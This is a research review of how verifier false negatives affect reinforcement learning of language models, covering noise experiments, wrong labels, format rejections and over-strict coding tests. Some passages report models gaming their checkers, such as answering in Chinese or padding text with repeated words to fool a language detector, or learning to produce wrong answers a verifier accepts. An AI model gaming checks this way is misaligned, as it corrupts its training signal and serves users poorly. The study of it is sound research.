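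Few experiments inject only false negatives. Most also introduce false positives, by flipping verdicts in both directions or replacing reference answers, so they are weaker evidence about false negatives.

### Runs with one kind of error

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. A program can compute the exact answers, so the only verifier errors were the ones they injected. They used the DAPO algorithm for 500 training steps, each with 64 new problems and four rollouts per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started at a success rate of about 20% and reached about 90% with clean rewards. They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems, with 16 answers per problem.

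Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They took unit test results as the true verdicts and flipped them at fixed rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They measured accuracy on 594 held-out problems and averaged it over five runs per setting.

The table gives the accuracy after training with clean rewards, with false negatives alone and with false positives alone.

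| Model and task | Error rate | Clean | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 20% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 50% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 20% | 93.5% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 50% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 70% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 14.6% |

Before training, the three models scored 20.6%, 16.2% and about 12.8%. With a false-negative rate (δ) of 50%, Qwen3-1.7B achieved 98% of the improvement it got from clean training, and OLMo3-7B achieved 83%. Qwen2.5-3B achieved 40% at a δ of 70%.

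Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise delays training without significantly affecting final performance. The Qwen3 results fit this conclusion, since differences of a point or so could occur by chance on a test of 500 problems. But the OLMo3 results don't fit it well, because at a δ of 50% the model got 20% of its answers wrong, compared with 6.5% after clean training. Even with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 87.0% of problems, compared with 96.2% after clean training.

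When training stops early, a run that is only delayed can seem to have a lower final performance. With four rollouts per problem and a success rate of 20%, a δ of 50% raises the expected share of groups in which every rollout is marked as a failure from 41% to 66%, so the noisy run starts slowly. The learning rate in these runs also followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end and leaves a delayed model little chance to catch up. When Egashira and colleagues trained a larger model, OLMo3-32B, for only 250 steps, the gaps between clean and noisy runs were wider, which they attribute to the shorter training.

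OLMo3-7B fell much further behind than Qwen3-1.7B even though both trained for 500 steps, so the training budget doesn't explain the difference. OLMo3 reached a higher accuracy with clean training, so it may have had more left to learn at the stage where false negatives slow learning most. This is a guess, and testing it would require longer runs.

### False negatives and false positives at equal J

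In each row of the table, the two noisy runs have the same Youden's index (J), so comparing them can show which type of error hurts a model more. At an error rate of 50%, false negatives lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 1.9 points less than false positives did, but they lowered OLMo3-7B's score by 7.4 points more.

Rad and colleagues infer from their Python runs that false negatives are more tolerable than false positives in this regime. The model scored 15.98% with false negatives and 14.64% with false positives, a difference of about eight problems out of 594. They made this comparison at only one value of J, 0.3. Their other noisy settings combined both errors, so we can't tell from those which error does more harm.

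The Python runs still support the view that false negatives do less harm than false positives on problems the model seldom solves. With groups of eight and a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, the average update keeps 33% of its noise-free push towards correct answers when the false-negative rate (δ) is 70%, and 27% when the false-positive rate (φ) is 70%. For a model close to mastering its training set, false negatives do more harm than false positives.

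The same calculation predicts almost no difference between false negatives and false positives in the arithmetic runs, because the two errors have similar effects in small groups. With groups of four and an error rate of 50%, false negatives leave 51% of the noise-free average update at a success rate of 20%, and false positives leave 49%. At a success rate of 90%, false negatives leave 48% and false positives 51%. The average update therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3 did slightly better with false negatives than with false positives, or why OLMo3 did much worse.

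*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that false negatives reduced performance faster than false positives. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. These problems are easier for those models than the Python problems were for Qwen2.5-3B, so a higher success rate could explain why the result differs from Rad and colleagues'. Together, the experiments do not show which error is more harmful in general.

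### Verdicts flipped in both directions

If an experimenter flips each verdict with probability p, the false-negative rate δ and the false-positive rate φ both equal p, so J = 1 − δ − φ = 1 − 2p. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives a J of 0.2, the same as a verifier that rejects 80% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. But two verifiers with the same J may not harm training equally, so showing that training tolerates 40% flips does not show that it tolerates 80% false negatives.

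In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie et al. (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained without the reversals. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions for a Llama model.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several ways of distributing the same share of flips. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and drew new errors each time a prompt came up.

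The table shows the final reward on 90 validation problems for four ways of flipping 10% of the training verdicts. The team scored the validation answers with accurate tests.

| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test result for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
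| One test result for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected single rollouts. This difference appeared in both models, but its size is uncertain because most settings had only one or two runs.

Algebra partly explains this tolerance. Flipping every reward in a group from r to 1 − r reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If each group is flipped with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its noise-free value, so the expected update points in the right direction as long as p is below one half.

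Whole-group flips also don't change the update when all the verdicts in a group agree. If all 16 programs are correct, flipping the group gives 16 zeros instead of 16 ones, and neither produces a gradient. If each rollout's verdict is instead flipped independently 10% of the time, 81% of such groups get mixed verdicts, and the update penalises the correct programs that were rejected. Independent false negatives have the same effect, so the results for single-rollout flips are more relevant to random rejection.

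Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B at rates up to 50%. The reward, averaged over two late evaluations, was 0.890 with clean verdicts, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, where the tests no longer carry information about correctness, it averaged 0.355 and varied widely between runs. Flipping 20% of groups lowered the reward by 0.006, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, and it does not include the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems.

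A response without a code block always received −0.25, so noise in the test results never affected this part of the reward. The untrained model scored only 0.487, and many early responses ran out of space before finishing an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to produce a complete program, which was subject to much less noise than the headline rates suggest.

A further sweep varied the error rates δ and φ separately, with errors applied to whole groups, but it cannot show which error is worse. A false negative alone sets every reward in the group to zero, and a false positive alone sets every reward to one, so either removes all reward differences between rollouts. If both occur together, they flip every reward in the group. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the learning signal unchanged, apart from the format penalty, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge.

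The sweep offers some evidence about temporary rejection of whole groups. With δ at 50% and φ at 5%, half of the groups lose their test signal and 2.5% have it reversed. That run's best reward was 0.896, compared with an average best of 0.900 for clean runs. This is one run judged at its best checkpoint, but it suggests that training on a small task can tolerate losing the test signal from half its groups when each prompt gets another chance later, which a permanently broken test does not allow.

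The same team also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The model's best accuracy was 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped. Clean training had improved the model by only six points, from 54.0%, and each setting had one run, so the test could easily have missed a real loss in accuracy.

El Mansouri and colleagues provide indirect evidence that noise can do more harm than this. They model errors as independent flips, and correcting for those errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code when a realistic reward model set the rewards. If the correction only undid damage from the noise, the noise had lowered accuracy by at least that much. The gains come from correcting for both false positives and false negatives, so false negatives may account for only part of the loss.

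### Wrong answer keys

Some experiments leave the verifier unchanged and replace reference answers with incorrect ones. Researchers often report the share of wrong labels in these experiments, but that share is not a false-negative rate.

A wrong reference answer raises δ to 1 on its prompt. It also makes the verifier accept any response that gives the same wrong answer, so φ may be above zero and J is −φ. For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer half the time and the wrong reference answer 20% of the time. The verifier then rewards 40% of the model's incorrect responses, J is −0.4, and training on the prompt makes the model worse at it. If the model never gives the reference answer, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

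*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to classify wrong labels. A wrong label is inactive if the model has zero probability of producing it, and active otherwise. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice a label's status depends on whether the wrong answer appears among the sampled rollouts. That status can change during training as the model's answers change.

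They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems from DAPO's dataset. For inactive labels, they replaced the reference answer with a string the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they replaced it during training with a wrong answer the model had just produced. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

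| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The untrained model averaged 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the other tests. No comparison run had every label correct, so the table shows how the damage grows with noise but not the total damage at each noise level.

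Inactive labels are the closer match to false negatives because they reject every correct answer to a prompt and reward nothing. The affected prompts are chosen at random. Even when only 80 of the 800 problems had usable labels, the model gained 11.4 points in mathematics. Most of the drop in score had occurred by 30% wrong labels, and scores hardly differed between 50% and 90%.

The number of usable problems cannot fully account for that pattern. In a larger experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 problems, 2,000 with correct labels and 2,000 with inactive ones. It averaged 40.5 in mathematics, below the 44.5 it reached with only 720 correct labels in the smaller set. Problems with inactive labels take up space in every batch, which could slow learning even when many usable problems remain. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the difference.

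Active labels produce the same false negatives as inactive labels but also add false positives. In mathematics, they lowered the score by 0.6 to 1.8 points more than inactive labels did at noise levels of 30% to 70%. At 90% noise, the difference was 14.5 points, and the model trained with active labels ended up worse than before training. On the other tests, active labels did more harm at every noise level. An experiment that uses wrong but believable answers as labels can therefore make training look much less tolerant of false negatives than it is.

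Some learning carries over from correctly labelled prompts to mislabelled ones. With 50% active labels, the accuracy of the model's most common answer at first rose at a similar rate on both kinds of problem, reaching more than 60%, but the mislabelled problems later fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all prompts share, since an update from one problem can improve answers to another. A model can therefore improve on a prompt whose own rewards carry no information if enough related prompts are rewarded correctly.

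Experiments with wrong labels can also contain fewer wrong labels than intended. For example, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers that Zhu and Kang collected were correct. If half of a dataset's labels came from such a pool, the true share of wrong labels would be about 42%. If all of them did, about one label in six would still reward correct answers, and a model that learned from them would seem to have learned from wrong labels alone.

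Zhu and Kang's results in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) are less favourable to noisy training. In Egashira and colleagues' summary, random reference answers made performance collapse, and wrong answers from another language model reduced the gains. These findings are good evidence against claims that labels hardly matter, but they are less informative about a verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers and almost never accepts wrong ones.

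### Slower learning or a lower end point

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors change the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as J is above zero and there is no KL penalty. Their experiments confirm that the sign of J matters. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 18.6% when J was positive (φ = 20%, δ = 10%), barely moved when J was zero (both rates 50%), and fell to 0.16% when J was negative (φ = 60%, δ = 50%).

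Those experiments do not establish the claim about the final outcome. With J above zero, validation accuracy kept rising over the 1,410 steps, but the noisy runs were still below the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. The noise could be only delaying learning, or the noisy runs could be improving towards a lower final accuracy.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more compute can close the gap in validation accuracy caused by verifier errors. Its GSM8K experiments injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and increased the number of rollouts per prompt. The gap persisted, and the returns to extra rollouts diminished sharply. The paper concludes that training compute cannot simply replace an accurate verifier, and that reducing false negatives is more effective than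 adding compute alone.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes all-fail groups rarer, but it does not restore the average update to the size it would have without noise, so it is not equivalent to training for more steps. On prompts the model usually solves, larger groups even widen the relative gap between clean and noisy updates, because they help a clean run more than a noisy one. If the number of steps stays fixed, the theory that noise only slows learning also predicts a persistent gap.

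The result still helps anyone deciding how to allocate compute, because sampling more answers per prompt is a common choice. Settling the dispute about the outcome would require continuing clean and noisy runs until both stopped improving, with a learning rate that stays high enough for the slower run to catch up. None of the experiments described here does this.

The training budget explains much of the disagreement about how harmful noise is. Plesner and colleagues' clean runs on Qwen3 8B reached their best reward after an average of about 209 of roughly 260 steps. The task was small enough that a slower run had time to approach the same level. With 20% of groups flipped, J was 0.6 and the model kept nearly all of its improvement. Rad and colleagues' Python task was larger and harder, and their model kept only about 73% of its improvement even with J at 0.7. Training will look more tolerant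 of noise on a benchmark the model soon masters than on one where it is still improving when the compute runs out.

Optimisers can also offset part of the slowdown. Adam, which Plesner and colleagues used, adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If noise merely halved every gradient, Adam would cancel much of that reduction. But it can also enlarge the random variation in the gradients along with the signal. Plesner and colleagues therefore warn that a weaker average gradient does not imply a proportionally smaller change in the model. This makes the theoretical speeds more useful for identifying harmful conditions than for predicting the exact number of extra steps.

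A KL penalty can lower the final success rate under random errors, but it cannot have caused the gaps in the runs by Rad and colleagues or Plesner and colleagues, because both groups set the penalty to zero.

Clipping also complicates the argument, because it limits how much GRPO rewards further changes in a response's probability when it makes several updates from the same rollouts, as it often does. When noise flips every reward in a group, the original and reversed objectives cancel exactly only while the probability is within the clipping limits. Plesner and colleagues show that outside those limits, an extra term pulls the probability back towards the allowed range. If the two errors affect whole groups independently, this term is proportional to the product of the false-negative rate δ and the false-positive rate φ. With false negatives alone it disappears, and the expected objective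 is exactly 1 − δ times the clean one. Clipping is therefore more a reason for caution about results with both errors than a reason to expect lasting harm from false negatives.

Random drift might turn a delay into a permanent loss on some hard prompts. In Rad and colleagues' model, a correct approach whose probability has reached zero never returns, because the language model no longer samples it. Each update also moves the probabilities partly by chance, because it uses a finite group of samples. If false negatives weaken the reinforcement of a rare correct approach, it is more likely to disappear by chance before training can strengthen it. Average accuracy could recover while those prompts remain unsolved. None of these experiments measured this effect directly.

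Results also depend on the model family. Plesner and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B runs reached an average best reward of 0.658 with clean verdicts, but had fallen to 0.505 by the end. Noise may have contributed to the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in a Llama model, but it need not be the only cause, since Llama runs can be unstable even with clean rewards. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues cite the finding in Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen models could improve in mathematics even from incorrect rewards. If part of the improvement doesn't depend on the verdicts being right, a high score after noisy training is poor evidence that the model learned from the correct signal in them.

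### Higher precision or a higher J

Developers can often make a verifier stricter, which reduces false positives but adds false negatives, or more lenient, which does the opposite. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early and warn that false positives are especially dangerous. The GSM8K study recommends reducing false negatives. Other experiments contradict the comparisons behind both pieces of advice.

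A developer who favours precision wants nearly all the answers a verifier accepts to be correct, even if it rejects many correct ones. Such a developer might choose a strict verifier with a δ of 30% and no false positives over a lenient one with no false negatives and a φ of 20%. The strict verifier has perfect precision but a J of 0.7, while the lenient one has a J of 0.8. With random errors and groups of eight, the two verifiers preserve the following shares of the clean push towards correct answers.

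| True success rate | Strict verifier (J = 0.7) | Lenient verifier (J = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 68% |
| 90% | 57% | 82% |

The strict verifier is slightly better on prompts the model seldom solves and much worse on prompts it usually solves. Precision matters more on hard prompts when groups are very large. At a 10% success rate, the strict verifier would then leave 82% of the clean push, compared with 53% for the lenient one. For random errors at ordinary group sizes, maximising J is the better default unless the training set consists mostly of very hard problems.

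Precision is an unreliable way to compare verifiers because it depends on how often the model is right. With the same error rates, the lenient verifier has a precision of 36% when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 98% when it succeeds 90% of the time. Plesner and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced the unit tests with language models as judges. Both judges passed over 90% of correct test results, but the best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge also had lower precision, which might have caused the worse result, or the weaker trained model might have lowered the judge's precision by producing fewer correct programs.

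The better argument for precision is that errors are not always random. A model can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that a verifier accepts, so φ can be low before training and rise later. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false positives of this sort led to lasting plateaus or collapse even when they were rare at first. A developer should therefore accept more false negatives than J alone would justify if the lenient verifier's false positives follow a pattern the model could learn to exploit.

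## Rejections tied to a format, a language or a solution method

When a verifier rejects correct answers for something the model can change, such as their format, the false-negative rate δ can fall during training because the model stops writing the answers that fail. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, this kind of rejection lowered one model's final accuracy by less than a point and the other's by between half a point and nine points. Rejecting a whole solution method can do more harm, and the loss will not show up in an accuracy test that uses the same verifier.

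### A rejected LaTeX delimiter

For these runs, Egashira and colleagues used the same models, task and training budget as in their random-noise experiments. In one run, the verifier rejected every correct answer containing the LaTeX delimiter that opens a displayed formula (a backslash and a square bracket). They chose this delimiter because it was the most common formatting pattern in training with clean rewards. In a second run, the verifier rejected every correct answer without the delimiter.

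The table gives accuracy on new problems, scored without the injected errors. The last column repeats the result for random rejection.

| Model | Clean rewards | Delimiter rejected | Delimiter required | Random rejection, δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| OLMo3-7B | 93.5% | 93.0% | 84.6% | 80.0% |

When the verifier rejected the delimiter, the model's true accuracy at first lagged behind the clean run. The model then learned not to use the delimiter, so more of its correct answers earned rewards, and its accuracy rose to about the clean run's level.

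Suppose two of the four rollouts in a group are correct, one with the delimiter and one without. Only the one without it passes, so it has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. The update makes the accepted format more likely, which lowers δ and makes the verdicts on later groups more accurate. Random rejection has no such feedback. This may explain why OLMo3 lost only 0.5 points when the verifier rejected answers with the delimiter but 13.5 under random rejection, although the two runs may have started with different values of δ.

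According to the paper's abstract, systematic false negatives have similar effects to random noise, in that they delay learning but lead to similar final performance. This matches both Qwen3 runs and the OLMo3 run in which the verifier rejected the delimiter. But when the verifier required the delimiter, OLMo3 finished 8.9 points below the clean run. Even with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 90.0% of problems, compared with 96.2% after clean training.

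One possible reason is that OLMo3 seldom wrote the delimiter at first, so the verifier accepted few of its correct answers. The learning rate shrank during these runs, so a late start would be hard to make up. A longer run could show whether the gap was only a delay.

### Correct answers in English

The most extreme rule failed every answer that langdetect, a language-detection program, classified as English. Both models initially answered almost entirely in English, so δ began close to 1. Once the models found answers that passed, δ fell quickly and their accuracy then rose, though later than in the format runs.

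Qwen3 got around the rule by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 did so by inserting repetitive English words that led langdetect to misclassify its text.

This escape is possible only if the model occasionally writes a correct answer that passes. Each training step used 256 rollouts, of which about 51 would be correct at the starting success rate of 20%. If 1% of those correct answers passed the English rule, there would be one every two steps on average. If none did, every rollout in every group would fail and the model would learn nothing.

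Egashira and colleagues classify the language runs as delayed, but they give training curves rather than final test scores, so it is unclear exactly how close the models came to clean training. Gupta and Joshi cite the same study for the claim that false negatives across a domain make training plateau. That claim matches the study's untested remark about a verifier that rejects every answer in a domain, but it does not describe the language runs. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi also give the switch to Chinese as an example of a model learning to work around its checker.

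Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the harm. A user who asks a question in English may not want an answer in Chinese or one padded with repeated words.

How a model escaped the rejection of English answers also mattered when Egashira and colleagues added a second fault. They still rejected every English answer, but now rewarded any other answer containing the word "Certainly". This only delayed Qwen3's training, because its Chinese answers avoided the word, but OLMo3's accuracy collapsed completely.

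### Learning to write a boxed answer

Models adapt more mildly to ordinary mathematics checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that models learn to append a boxed answer to pass Math-Verify, an observation they credit to *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Rule-based checkers often use text patterns to find the final answer. Chen and colleagues explain that these patterns can fail on long responses with many intermediate results, so a box makes the answer easier to find.

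The habit of boxing answers is usually harmless, and many prompts ask for a box anyway. But it can make a model seem to have learned more mathematics than it has. If the true success rate s stays at 50% while δ, the share of correct answers rejected, falls from 40% to zero, the observed pass rate rises from 30% to 50% through formatting alone.

Some of a real checker's rejections may be harder for models to adapt to. A model can avoid rejection on every arithmetic problem by dropping one delimiter, whereas a mathematics checker may require an interval on one question and a particular wording on another. Huang and colleagues found that false negatives from rule-based checkers held back training more as the model became stronger, which suggests that models do not learn to avoid them all.

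### Competition between correct methods

Some verifiers reject a solution for its method rather than for how the answer is written. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training coding agents, describes a task in which a program's help text omits one of its options. The obvious fix is to add the option to the text that the help function prints. But the test that decides the reward requires the function to return the text as a string, so a fix that only prints the corrected text gets zero reward. The evidence is a report from a language model that probed the task.

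Rad and colleagues' model of training can show what happens next, because it allows for several types of correct solution to the same prompt. Let yᵢ be type i's share of the correct solutions. When the verifier treats all correct types alike, the shares change according to

dyᵢ/dt = κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²),

where κ is positive as long as J is above zero. A type gains share if its current share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With two types at 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first type grows and the second shrinks.

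The type of correct solution that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Every correct solution gets the same expected advantage, but a common type appears in more rollouts and so receives more reinforcement. Random false negatives change only κ, which affects how quickly this happens but not which type takes over.

If the verifier rejects every correct solution of one type, the update treats that type as wrong. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring in 10% of attempts, uses the quadratic formula correctly in 60%, and gets the other 30% wrong. With accurate rewards, the formula would eventually displace factoring. If the verifier instead passes only solutions that use factoring, integrating Rad and colleagues' equations from this starting point gives the following path.

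| Factoring (passes) | Formula (correct but fails) | Wrong | True success rate | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 86% |
| 30% | 43% | 27% | 73% | 59% |
| 50% | 29% | 21% | 79% | 37% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 6% |

The observed pass rate rises by 80 points, but the true success rate rises by only 25. As the pass rate goes from 10% to 30%, the true success rate improves by only three points, because the model is mostly replacing one correct method with another. Responses that use the formula correctly lose probability fastest because they are the most common kind of rejected response.

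Partial rejection can also have this effect. With the same starting shares and large groups, factoring gains on the formula from the first update if the verifier rejects more than half of the correct formula solutions.

This idealised model of training covers one prompt and lets the probability of each solution type change separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. It still suggests that even accurate rewards reduce the variety of solutions over time, and that a verifier that rejects one method can change which method remains.

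### When losing a method costs accuracy

Switching methods reduces accuracy very little if the accepted method works on every task and the model can use it well. In the example, a model that is given only equations with simple factors could eventually solve all of them by factoring.

If the accepted method is rare, the switch can take too long. If the model factors correctly once in 1,000 attempts, for example, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a solution that passes. Rad and colleagues' approach implies that, among methods this rare, one that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many updates to become common.

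The accepted method may also be less reliable. If the model is wrong in 5% of attempts with the formula and 30% of attempts with factoring, switching to factoring can raise the observed pass rate while lowering true accuracy.

The verifier can do more harm if the method it accepts doesn't work on some tasks. Suppose half the equations have no simple factors. Before training, the model solves 60% of these with the formula, but the verifier rejects every solution. On the other half, training changes the model as the table shows, until it factors 90% of the time. In the worst case, this change carries over completely, and the model's use of the formula falls to 5% on both kinds of equation.

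Averaged over the two halves, true accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, while the observed pass rate rises from 5% to 45%. A model might instead learn to try the formula when factoring fails, but this verifier would never reward that.

Testing the model with the same verifier can't reveal this loss. The verifier counted the formula solutions as failures before training, so their disappearance doesn't lower the score. An independent check could substitute each proposed root into the equation, whatever method produced it. Running that check and counting the methods used, both before and after training, would show the loss of accuracy and variety.

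### Training on software tasks with over-strict tests

The closest evidence on rejected solutions comes from work on training coding agents, which are models that edit a software repository to resolve a reported issue. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of these tasks. They counted a test as over-strict only if an alternative fix failed it when they ran the test. Language models wrote the alternative fixes and judged whether they were reasonable. Two of the researchers independently examined 45 of the flagged checks and agreed that 33 required something the task did not specify.

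They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. For the audited set, they either removed tasks with over-strict tests or added the missing requirement to the task description. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on tasks from two separate benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
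|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks led to higher accuracy on both benchmarks, by 2.4 and 2.7 points, though results from individual runs overlapped on each. On 100 development tasks, accuracy ended at 53.0% with the audited tasks. With the original tasks, it peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. This decline doesn't fit the view that false negatives only delay learning.

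Over-strict tests may not explain the whole difference, because the audited set also contained more hard tasks on which the model could earn a reward. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

Their records show that false negatives influenced the updates. Of the 512 original tasks, 85 had over-strict tests that the starting model sometimes passed, and these tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups with a gradient. Another 57 had over-strict tests that it never passed, and they supplied only 0.9%. For 20 of the 85 tasks, the team could remove every over-strict check and rerun the tests. About 30% of the failed solutions then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with a gradient contained at least one of these solutions.

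One such task was to add a warning that a feature of pandas, a data-analysis library, would be removed. The issue did not specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence that the library's developers had used. All eight solutions in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of this test. The GRPO variant used gives each passing solution in that group an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so the update favours reproducing the developers' sentence.

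In another task, the test also checked a feature that was not in the issue. Of 40 solutions generated during training, 30 met the issue's requirements but received no reward, and the only rewarded solution went beyond them. Training on such a test can teach a model to make changes that nobody asked for.

Training reward did not reliably reveal these problems. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the original set after replacing the tasks the starting model never solved. This version produced the highest average training reward, 60.6%, compared with 57.8% for the audited tasks. However, it raised accuracy on the two benchmarks by an average of only 0.9 points over the starting model, compared with 3.9 points for the audited tasks.

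These experiments measured success rates rather than which methods the model used, so they don't test the prediction that a rejected method disappears. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better test cases improve reinforcement learning for competitive programming, but it judges tests both by how many correct programs they accept and by how many incorrect ones they reject, so the improvement could come from either. A direct experiment would reject one of two known methods and track how often the model used each, including on tasks where only the rejected method works.

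The tests in a separate benchmark can have the same kind of flaw, so the benchmark is not always an independent check. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce unstated details, and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. When they relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failing solutions passed.

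Zhang and colleagues assume that such errors affect all their trained models equally. But a model that has learned to guess the original developers' choices might do better on these benchmarks. If so, the scores would understate the benefit of training on audited tasks.

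## Recovering wrongly rejected answers during training

When a small language model re-checked rejected answers during training, the average math scores of the two models being trained rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer. Other methods keep the verifier's verdicts and adjust the training update for the verifier's error rates, but they can't identify which rejected answers were correct. Neither approach helps if the reference answer or the test is wrong, in which case someone has to repair the task.

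### A second check on rejections

Xu and colleagues built TinyV to re-check only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. If Prime Verifier accepts a response, the reward is 1. Otherwise, TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the model's boxed answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1. TinyV can therefore correct false negatives, but it can also add false positives and can't remove existing ones.

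TinyV is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on labelled answers. Some of the answers came from the audit of Big-Math, where the two judging models had labelled them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the rest as variations that a checker might wrongly reject, such as different LaTeX, a rounded number or an equivalent expression, and language models labelled those too. This produced 638,000 examples, of which the team used 159,000, half labelled "True" and half "False". They also trained a version that reasons before it answers, but it was too slow for reinforcement learning.

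A second check can restore the training signal for a group in which every answer was rejected. If a group of eight has two correct answers and Prime Verifier rejects both, every advantage is 0. If TinyV then accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If it accepts both, the group gets the same advantages as with a perfect verifier.

TinyV can still reject correct answers in two cases. It receives only what Prime Verifier extracts from the answer box, so a correct answer outside the box still fails. It also compares answers with the reference, so it will usually reject a correct answer when the reference is wrong.

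### Where TinyV's gains appear

Xu and colleagues repeated their training on hard-to-check Big-Math questions with TinyV backing up Prime Verifier. The table shows how many percentage points this added to each test score.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.04 | +6.43 |
| MATH | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Olympiad | +0.75 | −1.04 |
| AMC | −1.21 | +4.82 |
| Average | +2.64 | +2.80 |

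With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 51.82% to 54.46%, but almost all of the increase came from HardVerify-Math, the set of hard-to-check questions. Its average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.18 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6 points on those three, mostly by answering four more AMC questions correctly. TinyV clearly helped Qwen2.5-7B on the kind of question whose rewards it repaired, but there is little sign that it improved the model's mathematical reasoning more generally.

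The grading could bias these comparisons in either direction. Prime Verifier graded MATH, Olympiad and AMC, and it may have rejected correct answers in formats that training with TinyV did not penalize, which would lower the TinyV-trained models' scores. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and since TinyV had learned from language models' labels, the grader and TinyV might accept some of the same wrong answers, which would raise those models' scores.

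Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's 2026 journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and report the same average gains and 6% overhead. They also point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

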